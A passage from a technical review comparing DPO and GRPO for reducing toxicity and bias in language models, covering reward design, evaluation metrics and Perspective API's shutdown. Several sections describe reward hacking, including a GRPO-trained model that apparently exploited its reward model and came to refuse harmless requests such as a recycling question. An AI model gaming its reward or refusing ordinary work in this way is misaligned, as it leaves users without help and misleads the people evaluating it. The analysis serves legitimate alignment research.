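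A model trained with DPO would learn the same bias if the dispreferred texts mentioned a group or used a dialect more often than the preferred ones. Lee and colleagues' pairs might have this problem, because a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments steered the generation of the toxic texts. Any identity words that the classifier associated with toxicity could have become more common in those texts. A developer can check by counting such words in both halves of the pairs, and can then remove or rebalance pairs. The errors in the pairs don't change during training, although the model can still generalise from them to other text. GRPO can make the problem worse, because the policy can find a classifier mistake that nobody knew about and exploit it in thousands of new samples.

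Faal and colleagues designed their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, in response to the 2021 papers. They trained a BERT classifier on about 1.8 million Jigsaw comments to do six tasks at once: detect toxicity, name its type, and, as four separate tasks, identify mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. The tasks shared most of the network, but only the toxicity output went into the reward. Learning to recognise identities separately is meant to make the network less likely to confuse them with toxicity.

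The trained GPT-2 was tested on neutral Wikipedia prompts about different groups. The table shows the perplexity of the text and the share of prompts for which Perspective API rated at least one of 20 continuations as toxic.

| Prompts about | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5% → 2.2% | 71.2 → 77.7 |
| Men | 43.4% → 2.0% | 73.5 → 76.2 |
| African Americans | 44.7% → 1.8% | 83.4 → 78.2 |
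| Asian Americans | 37.5% → 3.4% | 81.4 → 78.7 |
| European Americans | 37.4% → 1.8% | 83.6 → 83.3 |
| Latino Americans | 43.0% → 2.0% | 81.1 → 74.2 |
| Religions | 45.3% → 2.0% | 71.2 → 95.1 |

Toxicity nearly disappeared for every group. But the result doesn't show that the identity tasks were responsible, because Faal and colleagues didn't run the same training with an ordinary classifier as the reward. When they compared the two classifiers directly, the six-task version found 90% of toxic comments and the ordinary one found 71%. Of the comments that the six-task version labelled toxic, 89% really were, compared with 83% for the ordinary one. These figures are averages over all comments, so they don't show whether false alarms fell for comments that mention minorities.

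Toxicity scores also don't measure erasure, since a model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned a religion would score very well. The 34% rise in perplexity for religious prompts may be a sign of this, but it could also mean that the text became less fluent. A better test would count how often the continuations still discuss the group and include prompts written in the group's dialect.

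### Token-level rewards, language-model judges and early stopping

GRPO normally gives every word in a text the same advantage, including the harmless words around an insult. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, instead give each token its own reward, based on how much it changes the classifier's score:

reward of a token = σ( score after the token − score before it )

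Suppose a classifier gives "so why would anyone believe this" a non-toxicity score of 0.90, and adding "moron" lowers the score to 0.10. The reward for "moron" is σ(−0.80), or 0.31, while a word that leaves the score unchanged gets 0.50. The insult therefore gets a lower reward than the rest of the question.

Li, Wei and colleagues also wanted to stop the policy from fitting the classifier's quirks. They divided all the rewards in the training pool into intervals with equal numbers of tokens, then added random noise to each reward while keeping it within its interval. This preserves large differences between rewards but makes small ones random. When they left out this step in an experiment on controlling sentiment, both accuracy and variety declined. The noise might also partly help with nearly equal scores, but if most scores in the pool are close together, the interval boundaries will be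 too, and trivial differences can still put scores in different intervals.

On the continuation task, their method gave GPT-2 Large a toxicity probability of 0.105, compared with 0.130 for PPO, and slightly lower perplexity. But using the classifier to reward individual tokens doesn't correct the classifier's errors. If the score drops at the word "gay" in a harmless sentence, a token-level reward penalizes that word specifically, so it might suppress identity terms more efficiently than a reward for the whole text. Li, Wei and colleagues also expect reward hacking when the scorer is too simple, though they didn't observe it in their experiments, and they suggest adding further constraints.

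Cao and colleagues get token-level rewards from a language model instead. GPT-3.5 marks the toxic passages in the policy's text, and PPO trains the policy on these marks combined with Perspective API's score for the whole text. GPT-2 Large learned from fewer samples and became less toxic with this combination than with Perspective API's score alone. Using only the language model's marks also worked better than using only Perspective API's score, even though Perspective API was used for the final evaluation.

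Unlike a small classifier, a language-model judge can read the source and follow instructions about dialect, stance or quoted slurs. That makes it the most promising of these remedies for rewriting, but Cao and colleagues didn't test it on that task. They asked the model only to identify toxic passages, and they wanted its verdicts to agree with Perspective API, so it was not an independent check. Their results also don't show whether such a judge is less biased against minority dialects.

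Another approach, used in *STAR-GRPO* (2026), is to score each output in two ways and weaken the update when the two scores suggest that the reward is unreliable. In one experiment, this stopped a runaway rise in the exploited score while the more trustworthy score improved. For toxicity, two classifiers trained on different data could provide the two scores. The method would offer little protection against errors that both classifiers share, such as a bias common among annotators.

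Early stopping is simpler, and it can help when the damage comes late, as in Villate-Castillo and colleagues' chatbot, where the toxicity fell early and the stock reply took over later. But developers can't use the reward to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising or stays high while the text gets worse. They need a measure that isn't part of the reward, such as similarity to the source, the share of repeated replies, or people's judgements of samples. DPO also needs a separate measure. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs stops improving, as Lee and colleagues did, guards against memorising the training pairs. But if a classifier's errors occur throughout the pairs, the held-out ones contain them too, and the loss can keep improving as the model learns those errors.

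## How far automatic scores agree with human readers

Nearly all the gains reported so far are in automatic scores. They are real improvements only if people also find the text readable, less toxic and, in the rewriting task, faithful to its source. Researchers have checked this for rewriting by comparing the scores with people's judgements of the same outputs. The more pressing problem for continuation is that most results depend on one commercial classifier, Perspective API, which has changed over the years and closes at the end of 2026.

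### 16,600 rewrites judged by native speakers

The largest comparison uses TextDetoxEval, the dataset behind *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*. It contains the human judgements from the TextDetox 2024 competition, where 20 systems rewrote toxic sentences in nine languages. Native speakers judged about 16,600 pairs of source and rewrite, drawn from 100 source sentences per language. For toxicity, they saw both texts in random order and picked the more toxic one, or neither. For meaning, they answered yes or no to whether the two texts meant much the same. For fluency, they rated each text separately, and a rewrite passed if it was at least as fluent as its source.

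The researchers then calculated Spearman correlations between the human judgements and automatic scores. The correlation is 1 if two measures rank the outputs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Quality | Score used in 2024 | Alternative | Which agreed better with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | ChrF, the overlap with a human rewrite | XCOMET, a model built to grade translations | XCOMET; ChrF was at or near zero in seven languages |
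| Meaning | Similarity to the source | Similarity to the source and to a human rewrite, combined | The source alone did best in five languages |
| Toxicity | A classifier's score for the rewrite | The same classifier's scores for source, rewrite and human rewrite, compared | The comparison, in every language but English |
| All three | Product of the older scores | Product of the newer scores | The newer product; the older one did worst in all nine languages |

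The result for meaning surprised the researchers, who suspect that annotators favoured rewrites close to the source's wording and undervalued good paraphrases. A simpler explanation is that similarity to the human rewrite had little to do with the question the annotators answered, since they compared the output with the source and never saw the human rewrite.

Prompted language models did not reliably match human judgements either. GPT-4.1 mini agreed well with people about toxicity, but on meaning the combined similarity score agreed with people better than the prompted models did in six languages. On fluency, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation with human judgements below 0.35 for every prompted language model. Even so, in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian, a prompted Llama model agreed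 with people better than the compact version of XCOMET that the competition uses, so *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) can't be right to describe XCOMET's agreement with human fluency judgements as near-perfect.

The human labels partly explain the low correlation for fluency. In the 12,279 pairs that Dementieva and colleagues set aside for training judges, 92% of the rewrites passed on fluency, and models fine-tuned on these labels learned to pass everything. With labels this lopsided, even a finely graded score that ranked every fluent rewrite above every faulty one would reach a correlation of only about 0.47, because the labels don't distinguish between the many rewrites that passed. A low correlation for fluency is therefore weaker evidence against XCOMET than it seems.

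These results apply only partly to the English J used on ParaDetox, which measures fluency with a grammar classifier instead of ChrF. They also pool rewrites of different sentences. A score that is often wrong about single outputs can still rank whole systems fairly well when averaged over hundreds of sentences. GRPO doesn't benefit from this averaging because it relies on score differences between a few rewrites of one sentence.

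### Scoring against a human rewrite

The TextDetox 2025 competition, which covered 15 languages, adopted the newer scores. Its joint score still multiplies the same three qualities, but each part now also depends on a human rewrite of the same source.

The toxicity part starts from the classifier's probability that the output is non-toxic. If the output is more toxic than the source, the score drops to 0. If it is at least as clean as the human rewrite, the score rises to 1. This removes the reward for making a sentence cleaner than the human rewrite. In the earlier example of a complaint whose writer mentions being gay, the rewrite that kept this fact had a non-toxicity of 0.90, and the one that left it out had 0.98. If the human rewrite also keeps the fact and has a non-toxicity of 0.90, both outputs get 1, so leaving the fact out no longer raises the score.

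For similarity, the formula is

SIM = 0.4 × cos(source, output) + 0.6 × cos(human rewrite, output)

Suppose the source and the human rewrite have a similarity of 0.80. If texts are compared only with the source, an unchanged copy scores 1 and the human rewrite scores 0.80. Under the 2025 formula, the copy scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.88 and the human rewrite scores 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 = 0.92. The human rewrite now correctly ranks higher, but only by 0.04. The highest possible score, about 0.95, would go to a text whose embedding lies between those of the source and the human rewrite, so a system can still beat the human rewrite by editing less than the person did.

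A system also loses points when its rewrite is good but worded differently from the single human rewrite. And the score is easy to exploit if a system has access to that human rewrite. Dang and D'Elia fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and ranked first on the automatic leaderboard, both for the nine languages with training pairs and for the six without. Their paper describes sampling three rewrites per sentence, computing the joint score of each against "the available reference neutral sentence", and submitting the best. If those were the test references, the system chose its submissions using the same human rewrites it was scored against.

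The organisers also rescored the entries, replacing the toxicity and similarity parts of the score with a Llama model fine-tuned on the 2024 human judgements. The Gemma system then fell behind one other entry in each group of languages. Its lead on the nine languages had already been small, at 0.685 against 0.675 for an ORPO-trained model that Rykov and colleagues had entered a year earlier and the organisers reused as a baseline.

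### Light edits against free rewrites

Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, asked people why they preferred one rewrite to another, which a correlation doesn't explain. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct rewrote 60 English sentences using two prompts. The unguided prompt asked for a respectful version of the whole sentence, while the span-guided prompt listed the harmful words and told the model to change only those. All 31 annotators compared the two versions of every sentence without knowing which was which, giving 1,860 judgements.

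Half the sentences came from HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators had marked the harmful words, and Park collected the rest. Park sorted all the sentences into 30 "strong" and 30 "mild". For the HateXplain half, strong meant hate speech and mild meant merely offensive language. A version won a sentence if it got more annotator votes than either the other version or "no clear difference".

| Sentences | Span-guided won | Unguided won | Undecided |
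|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (30) | 14 | 13 | 3 |
| Mild (30) | 1 | 26 | 3 |
| All (60) | 15 | 39 | 6 |

Annotators who preferred the span-guided version mostly said that the unguided one changed too much (42%) or that the span-guided one kept the meaning better (27%). Those who preferred the unguided version mostly said that the span-guided one was still too harmful (36%) or that the unguided one removed more toxicity (29%). For example, the span-guided version of one insult deleted the swear word but left "You're a waste of space", and 25 annotators preferred the unguided "You don't seem to be contributing much right now". But when the source called someone a liar and a fraud, the unguided version replaced the accusation with a suggestion to clear up a misunderstanding, and most annotators preferred the span-guided version, which kept the doubt about the person's honesty.

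A light edit can also ruin the meaning. When told to change only the harmful word in "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak", the model replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful". Almost every word stays the same, but the first half no longer criticizes the comment, so the second half doesn't make sense.

The automatic ranking of the two versions depends almost entirely on a weight that the researcher has to choose. Park scored the 30 HateXplain pairs with

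score = w × (reduction in toxicity) + (1 − w) × similarity

using Perspective API for toxicity and BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, for similarity.

| Weight on toxicity, w | Share of pairs won by the span-guided version |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% |
| 0.2 | 70.0% |
| 0.4 | 43.3% |
| 0.6 | 30.0% |
| 0.8 | 26.7% |
| 1 | 23.3% |

For a given source, ranking by reduction in toxicity is the same as ranking by non-toxicity, so this score is the weighted sum from the GRPO rewards on another scale. Yu and colleagues' weight of 5 corresponds to a w of 5/6, or 0.83, well within the range where free rewriting wins. Human readers here also preferred free rewriting overall, but their preference was strong on mild sentences and nearly tied on strong ones, a pattern that no single weight reproduced. In a larger automatic test with 300 sentences, five models and a w of 0.6, the span-guided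 share differed by at most eight points between hate speech and offensive language.

Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, judged the same 60 pairs and also missed the pattern. On sentences where both the model and the human majority chose a version, they agreed 67% and 69% of the time, respectively. Always choosing the unguided version would have matched the human majority more often, on 39 of the 54 sentences where people had reached a decision, or 72%.

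The study is small, and nobody validated the split into strong and mild, so the difference between the groups may not be due to severity. The two prompts also differ in both the list of harmful words and the instruction to edit only those words. These limitations don't affect the most important finding for reward design, which is that a rewrite can fail by changing too little or too much, and a single weighted score doesn't show which.

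### Do trained models beat people?

On ParaDetox, Yu and colleagues' GRPO-trained Llama has a higher joint score (J) than the human references, 69.61 against 65.36. Almost all of this lead comes from similarity to the source (SIM), where the model scores 82.39 and the references 77.33. The model's SIM and J are both 6.5% higher, while its style transfer accuracy (STA) and fluency (FL) are within half a point of the human figures. Yu and colleagues' Qwen model has lower STA and FL than the human references but still gets a higher J because its SIM is 83.93.

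An unchanged copy of the toxic sentence would score 100 on SIM. The two models' scores are between a fifth and a third of the way from the human rewrites' score to 100, as one would expect if they edited less. The older BART model, trained on human rewrites, fits the same pattern. It removes less toxicity than people do, but its SIM of 85.77 raises its J above that of the human rewrites.

The models aren't necessarily worse than people, because some ParaDetox references lose the point of the source, and a model that kept it would rightly score higher on SIM. Counting the words each rewrite changes would show whether the models edit more lightly than people do, and human readers could judge in a blind comparison whether the lighter edits are better.

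How much SIM favours light edits also depends on the embedding model. The ParaDetox workers changed little more than one thing per sentence, and SIM fell to 0.77. In *AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote 10,500 harmful Arabic posts in standard Arabic and three dialects. Word edits averaged 94% to 123% of the source's length, but average similarity, measured with a different embedding model, was still 0.92 to 0.93. El-Haj takes this as evidence that the meaning survived. It could equally mean that this model gives high scores to any two posts on the same subject. SIM scores from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same embedding model.

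The rescored TextDetox 2025 results include the human references, so they offer another comparison. These are the joint scores from the fine-tuned Llama judge, as Dang and D'Elia report them:

| Rewrites | English | Chinese | French | Amharic | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.846 | 0.716 | 0.724 | 0.742 | 0.887 |
| Dang and D'Elia's system | 0.871 | 0.796 | 0.889 | 0.614 | 0.592 |

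Averaged across languages, human rewrites score slightly higher where training pairs exist (0.820 against 0.798) and much higher where they don't (0.828 against 0.720). The French result is hard to take at face value, because a computational linguist with long annotation experience wrote the French references by hand. The judge was trained on human ratings in nine other languages, so its French scores are an extrapolation. When people rated the 2024 entries, human rewrites scored well above Rykov and colleagues' second-placed system.

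### Grading with a relative of the training classifier

Cao and colleagues trained and graded their models with the same classifier, so the grades couldn't reveal its mistakes. Overlap between training and grading is often harder to spot, because many toxicity classifiers share training data. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and found it at every stage, from labelling and filtering the training data to grading the finished models.

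The best-known DPO results have a mild form of this problem. Lee and colleagues used a classifier trained on comments labelled by Jigsaw to steer the toxic half of their pairs. They then measured the result with Perspective API, which Jigsaw also makes. Yang and colleagues trained models on the same pairs and scored them with Detoxify, a separate program trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Lower scores on both classifiers are good evidence that the model writes fewer of the things Jigsaw's annotators call toxic, but weaker evidence about veiled hostility, which these classifiers often miss, or harmless dialect, which they often flag.

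Yu and colleagues graded outputs with a different classifier from the one in their reward, but the reward classifier was apparently trained on ParaDetox, which is also the source of their main test sentences. This is another reason to give more weight to their tests on two other datasets.

### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw is closing Perspective API, which will stay active until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas after February, and it offers no help with moving to another tool.

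Comparisons between papers were already unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving versions or announcing every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts. In 2020, about 22,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts counted as toxic, but by February 2023 fewer than 12,000 did. They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, 24 models changed rank, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd.

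Scores for detoxification methods also changed. UDDIA, published only months earlier, had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% in its paper and 23.6% when the same outputs were rescored. Because the classifier mostly became more lenient, a new method looks better than it is when its paper copies the older methods' published scores. Rescoring did not improve all methods' scores equally, and UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had before.

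The figures quoted in earlier sections may show the same drift. Before detoxification, GPT-2 Large had a toxicity probability of 0.520 in Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper and 0.254 in a 2025 paper that used it as a baseline. Its perplexity was about 25 in both, which suggests a similar set-up, though differences in prompts or sampling could also explain part of the gap. A method that scored 0.25 would have cut GPT-2 Large's toxicity by about half in the 2021 paper, but the same score would be almost no reduction in the 2025 paper.

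Before-and-after comparisons within one paper, such as Lee and colleagues', are much safer than comparisons across papers if the researchers scored both versions of the model at about the same time. A later version of the classifier would probably also show a large drop in toxicity, though the scores would differ.

The scores are also harder to interpret than their 0-to-1 scale suggests. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Even if the scores are accurate probabilities for that dataset, they overstate the risk where toxic texts are less common. In a collection where 5% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a probability of about 32%. Scores also differ between languages. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Li and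 colleagues found that DPO in English reduced toxicity less in Hindi than in most European languages, but the classifier may have missed much of the Hindi abuse both before and after training.

After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to use it to score old or new continuations. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these don't cover what new models write. Anyone comparing a new method with DPO or PPO will have to generate or obtain the older methods' outputs and score everything with another classifier.

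The replacements have their own problems. Detoxify is open, and researchers can keep using a fixed version, but it covers only seven languages, so they couldn't use it to repeat Li and colleagues' 17-language test. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. Open safety models such as Llama Guard let researchers write their own definition of toxicity into the prompt, so two papers using the same model may measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open classifiers with a stated version.

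## What comparisons of DPO and GRPO show

DPO and GRPO are hard to compare fairly because they learn from different material:

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred text | Prompts, and a way to score any text |
| Trains on the policy's new outputs | No | Yes |
| Models in memory | Policy and reference model | Policy, scoring models and, with a KL penalty, the reference model |
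| Sampling during training | None | Several outputs per prompt on every pass |
| Where developers can specify meaning | In the choice of pairs | In the reward |

DPO requires the most work before training, when people or other models have to produce the preference pairs, whereas GRPO requires the most work during training. In *BiasGRPO*, for example, the policy generated four texts for each of 20,999 prompts on each of three passes, or about 252,000 texts. Scoring them took comparatively little compute, because the reward model has only 0.1 billion parameters and the policy has 2.7 billion.

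### GRPO ahead on social bias

*BiasGRPO* uses Phi-2 as the policy, a Microsoft model with no earlier training against bias. About half the prompts are questions that probe for prejudice, and most of the others are the opening words of online comments. DPO used a favourable and an unfavourable response to each prompt, and commercial language models wrote most of these responses. GRPO and PPO used the same prompts with a reward model instead of these pairs.

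To build the reward model, the researchers had three commercial models pick the most and least biased sentence in each of 9,000 sets of four. They converted these choices into scores from 0 to 1 and trained RoBERTa, a small network similar to BERT, to predict the scores.

The table shows average toxicity for two sets of prompts. BOLD contains prompts about race, gender and religion. BBQ contains questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

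| Test | Phi-2 | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| Correct answers, BBQ | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Correct answers, TruthfulQA | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |

GRPO's lead over DPO is statistically significant on the first three tests. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, where GRPO lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.0368 to 0.0276 and DPO only to 0.0352. But all three methods slightly lowered Llama's score on BBQ, and GRPO lowered it the most, from 48.7% to 47.2%.

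Several choices put DPO at a disadvantage. The researchers told the commercial models to keep profanity, slurs and strong toxicity out of the unfavourable endings for online comments, so the DPO training data contained few examples of the open abuse that RealToxicityPrompts can draw out. They also used a variant of DPO called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which limits how far the log-ratios of the two texts can move apart. Finally, they gave all three methods a learning rate of 0.000001, while Li and colleagues got their largest drop in toxicity from DPO at ten times that rate. DPO barely changed Llama's toxicity, so the rate may have been too low for it.

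Some of the sentences used to train the reward model came from BBQ, which may have helped GRPO and PPO on that test.

### GRPO behind on harmful requests

In *f-GRPO & Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking on a different task, refusing harmful requests while still answering safe ones. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B. For DPO, they used a dataset of compliant answers and refusals. For GRPO, they used a reward model that other researchers had trained on general preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

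They also introduced two methods of their own. The first, f-GRPO, divides each group of outputs into those with above-average and below-average rewards. Its loss estimates an f-divergence between the two sets, which is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. KL divergence is one example. The second method is a hybrid that adds preference pairs:

hybrid loss = λ × (loss on preference pairs) + (1 − λ) × (f-GRPO loss)

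The model learns only from pairs when λ = 1 and only from the reward when λ = 0. The hybrid runs used λ = 0.5. The researchers tried six divergences, and the table shows the results for reverse KL next to those for ordinary DPO and GRPO. The first kind of attack adds text optimised to make a model comply, and the second comes from SALAD, a collection of harmful prompts. The overall score averages robustness and usefulness on a scale from 0 to 100.

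| Model and training | Optimised attacks that succeeded | SALAD attacks that succeeded | Instructions followed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DPO | 37.2% | 78.9% | 54.8% | 42.7 |
| 7B, GRPO | 62.2% | 66.5% | 46.8% | 38.2 |
| 7B, f-GRPO | 41.6% | 35.5% | 49.6% | 47.7 |
| 7B, pairs only | 1.2% | 8.8% | 51.9% | 63.9 |
| 7B, hybrid | 0% | 4.8% | 51.0% | 66.3 |
| 1.5B, DPO | 86.0% | 62.3% | 35.7% | 30.3 |
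| 1.5B, GRPO | 98.0% | 96.6% | 2.5% | 16.8 |
| 1.5B, f-GRPO | 67.8% | 56.0% | 27.3% | 32.5 |
| 1.5B, pairs only | 5.0% | 23.3% | 40.9% | 57.1 |
| 1.5B, hybrid | 0% | 32.4% | 38.5% | 55.4 |

Across both model sizes and all six divergences, the hybrid scored higher overall than f-GRPO. It beat training on preference pairs alone in only six of the twelve cases, four of them with the larger model. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore seems to come from the preference data, and the benefit of adding a reward is uncertain. DPO itself did poorly. Its lead over GRPO on the larger model was small, and GRPO resisted the SALAD attacks better.

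Haldar and colleagues link GRPO's weak results to reward hacking. They say the policy exploited flaws in the reward model and ended up refusing everything. In one of their examples, the smaller GRPO model answers a question about recycling with "I cannot provide guidance or support that violates human rights". That model followed only 2.5% of instructions, which fits this explanation. Its internal representations of safe and harmful prompts were also closer together after training, as one would expect if it treated both alike.

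Its 98% failure rate under attack is unexpected, because a model that refuses everything should be very hard to attack. The test may have counted refusals as compliance. One refusal begins "I am not providing any content", which a program that looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" could miss. The paper also doesn't report whether the reward rose as the answers got worse, which would distinguish reward hacking from training that simply failed.

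The f-GRPO results also cast doubt on the idea that exploiting the reward model was the main problem. According to the paper's theory, f-GRPO optimizes the reward more thoroughly than GRPO, because each round leaves probability only on above-average outputs. It should therefore have done worse, but it had a higher overall score than GRPO in eleven of twelve cases. However, the theory assumes unlimited samples, and the experiments used four per prompt.

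Instruction-following scores are better evidence against the reward model. All seven 7B runs that used only the reward scored between 42% and 50%, while every run with preference pairs scored between 50% and 57%. The reward alone seems to have been a poor guide to usefulness, whichever loss the researchers used.

### GRPO behind on human toxicity ratings

A third comparison used data closer to detoxification. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. They used the ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For DPO, they used the higher-rated response as the preferred text. For GRPO, they converted the ratings into rewards, giving a response 1 if a rater strongly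 disagreed that it was toxic and 0 if the rater strongly agreed.

GPT-4o mini then scored the trained models' responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 on average and GRPO by 0.020. DPO also improved emotional awareness more, by 0.084 versus 0.029. When the researchers used DPO with the toxicity ratings alone, toxicity fell by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the reduction in toxicity smaller.

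GRPO may hardly have trained these models, so the eightfold difference isn't decisive. After GRPO, the seven models' accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, and for four of them it didn't change at all. DPO on the same combined data changed accuracy by up to 2.2 points in either direction.

A likely reason is that GRPO needs a score for every new text, and people had rated only the 1,761 existing responses. The paper doesn't explain how the reward function rated new ones. If it reused a stored rating for each prompt, every output in a group would have had the same reward, and the model would have learned nothing from the ratings. DPO trains on the rated responses themselves, which makes it more practical when the only signal is a fixed set of human judgements.

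### Which explanations the researchers tested

*BiasGRPO* tested three possible reasons for GRPO's success: the reward model, the size of the group, and the use of the policy's own outputs. To test the last, the researchers added online DPO, in which the policy generates its own pairs during training.

| Training of Phi-2 | Toxicity, BOLD | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Correct answers, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
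| DPO | 0.0222 | 0.0234 | 28.2% |
| Online DPO | 0.0290 | 0.0261 | 27.6% |
| GRPO, 2 outputs per prompt | 0.0243 | 0.0242 | 27.8% |
| GRPO, 4 outputs | 0.0140 | 0.0198 | 31.2% |
| GRPO, 8 outputs | 0.0124 | 0.0115 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, 4 outputs, different reward model | 0.0219 | 0.0223 | 31.0% |

GRPO's lead over DPO on both toxicity tests depended heavily on the reward model. The lead almost disappeared when the researchers replaced their reward model with an existing one trained on human labels for stereotypes, whose scores correlated less strongly with Perspective API's "identity attack" scores (0.38 instead of 0.47). GRPO still led on BBQ.

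Group size also mattered. With two outputs, GRPO did slightly worse than DPO on all three tests. Two outputs with unequal rewards always get advantages of +1 and −1, so the model learns only which one is better, much as it does in online DPO. The researchers conclude that comparing several outputs is the main reason for GRPO's success. But a model that writes eight outputs per prompt also trains on four times as much text as one that writes two. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to keep the total amount of text constant.

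Online DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, so training on the policy's own outputs was not enough by itself. The fixed pairs used in ordinary DPO may have helped because stronger models wrote most of them.

These experiments don't explain why GRPO did badly in the work of Haldar and colleagues, who used one reward model and four outputs throughout. Their reward model, trained on general helpfulness and harmlessness, may suit their task less well than a purpose-built one suits social bias, but they didn't try another. In their hybrid, preference pairs improved results with the same reward model and starting models, which shows that changing the data helps.

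Neither paper tested how much the starting model matters. Phi-2's average toxicity was already below 0.03, so most groups probably contained acceptable text. Haldar and colleagues don't report how often their models refused harmful requests before training. If refusals were rare, GRPO had little good behaviour to reinforce. But the smaller model learned to refuse a question about recycling, so a lack of refusals can't be the whole explanation.

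The KL penalty is also untested. *BiasGRPO* doesn't report its strength, and Haldar and colleagues set β to 0.1 for every method. That is not the same constraint in DPO and GRPO, as one of their own results implies. They prove that, without clipping and with unlimited samples, each round of GRPO aims at the policy

target(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp( advantage / β ) / Z(x)

This is the formula from which DPO starts, with the advantage in place of the reward. The mean reward is the same for every output to a prompt, so it cancels out. With s for the standard deviation of the rewards, that leaves

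target(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp( reward / (β × s) ) / Z′(x)

GRPO's effective penalty for drifting is therefore β × s instead of β, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt. With β = 0.1, the effective penalty is 0.005 if s is 0.05 and 0.2 if s is 2. When a policy's outputs all score about the same, the penalty barely restrains it, and this is also when small errors in the reward model matter most. Comparisons of the two methods should vary β separately for each.

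The safety experiments also used a learning rate 50 times as high as the one in *BiasGRPO*. They trained only small add-on matrices, which usually need higher rates, but nobody tested whether GRPO would have stayed stable at a lower one.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO and GRPO on a general task, using three small models trained on versions of UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences about chatbot answers. On MT-Bench, which grades answers out of 10, the two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other for every model. The models scored about the same before this training, though, so the tie may only mean that neither method changed much of what MT-Bench measures. GRPO did make it easier for a simple classifier to separate preferred from dispreferred answers using the models' internal states, while DPO made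 this harder in two of the three models.

### No comparison measured meaning

No study seems to have trained models with both methods on the same toxicity data and measured whether the outputs keep the intended meaning. Ali and colleagues come closest on the data, but they scored the trained models only for toxicity, emotional awareness and general knowledge. People had rated the original responses for helpfulness, including relevance to the prompt, but the researchers didn't rate the trained models' responses this way. Part of DPO's larger drop in toxicity could therefore come from responses becoming vaguer.

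In two examples from *BiasGRPO*, the GRPO version of Phi-2 departs from the prompt. One prompt claims that there is a jihadist in the White House. The original Phi-2 and the DPO and PPO versions stay on that subject, while the GRPO version continues "I have a friend who is a former member of the U.S. Army". Another prompt asks the model to fill a blank with "he" or "she", and the GRPO version writes "the activist". *BiasGRPO* presents both as desirable safety behaviour and notes that GRPO didn't lower the TruthfulQA score. But multiple-choice questions can't measure whether a continuation follows from its prompt. The reward model was trained on isolated sentences, so it didn't learn to score a relevant harmless sentence above an irrelevant one.

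For the continuation task, these results make it plausible that GRPO can remove more toxicity than DPO when it has a well-matched reward model and at least four outputs per prompt. They don't establish how much relevance the outputs lose as a result. The safety results suggest that a general reward model can make a policy less useful, a problem that preference pairs may prevent.

The comparisons provide almost no direct evidence about rewriting, because none of the models had a source sentence to preserve. Yu and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT but not with DPO, and Rykov and colleagues used ORPO without a GRPO version. Their J scores can't be used to compare the methods either, because they measure fluency differently. A fair test would start both methods from the same SFT model and use the same composite reward. That reward would be used to choose DPO's pairs from the SFT model's rewrites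 and to score the new rewrites generated during GRPO training. People could then judge which model's rewrites keep more of the source.
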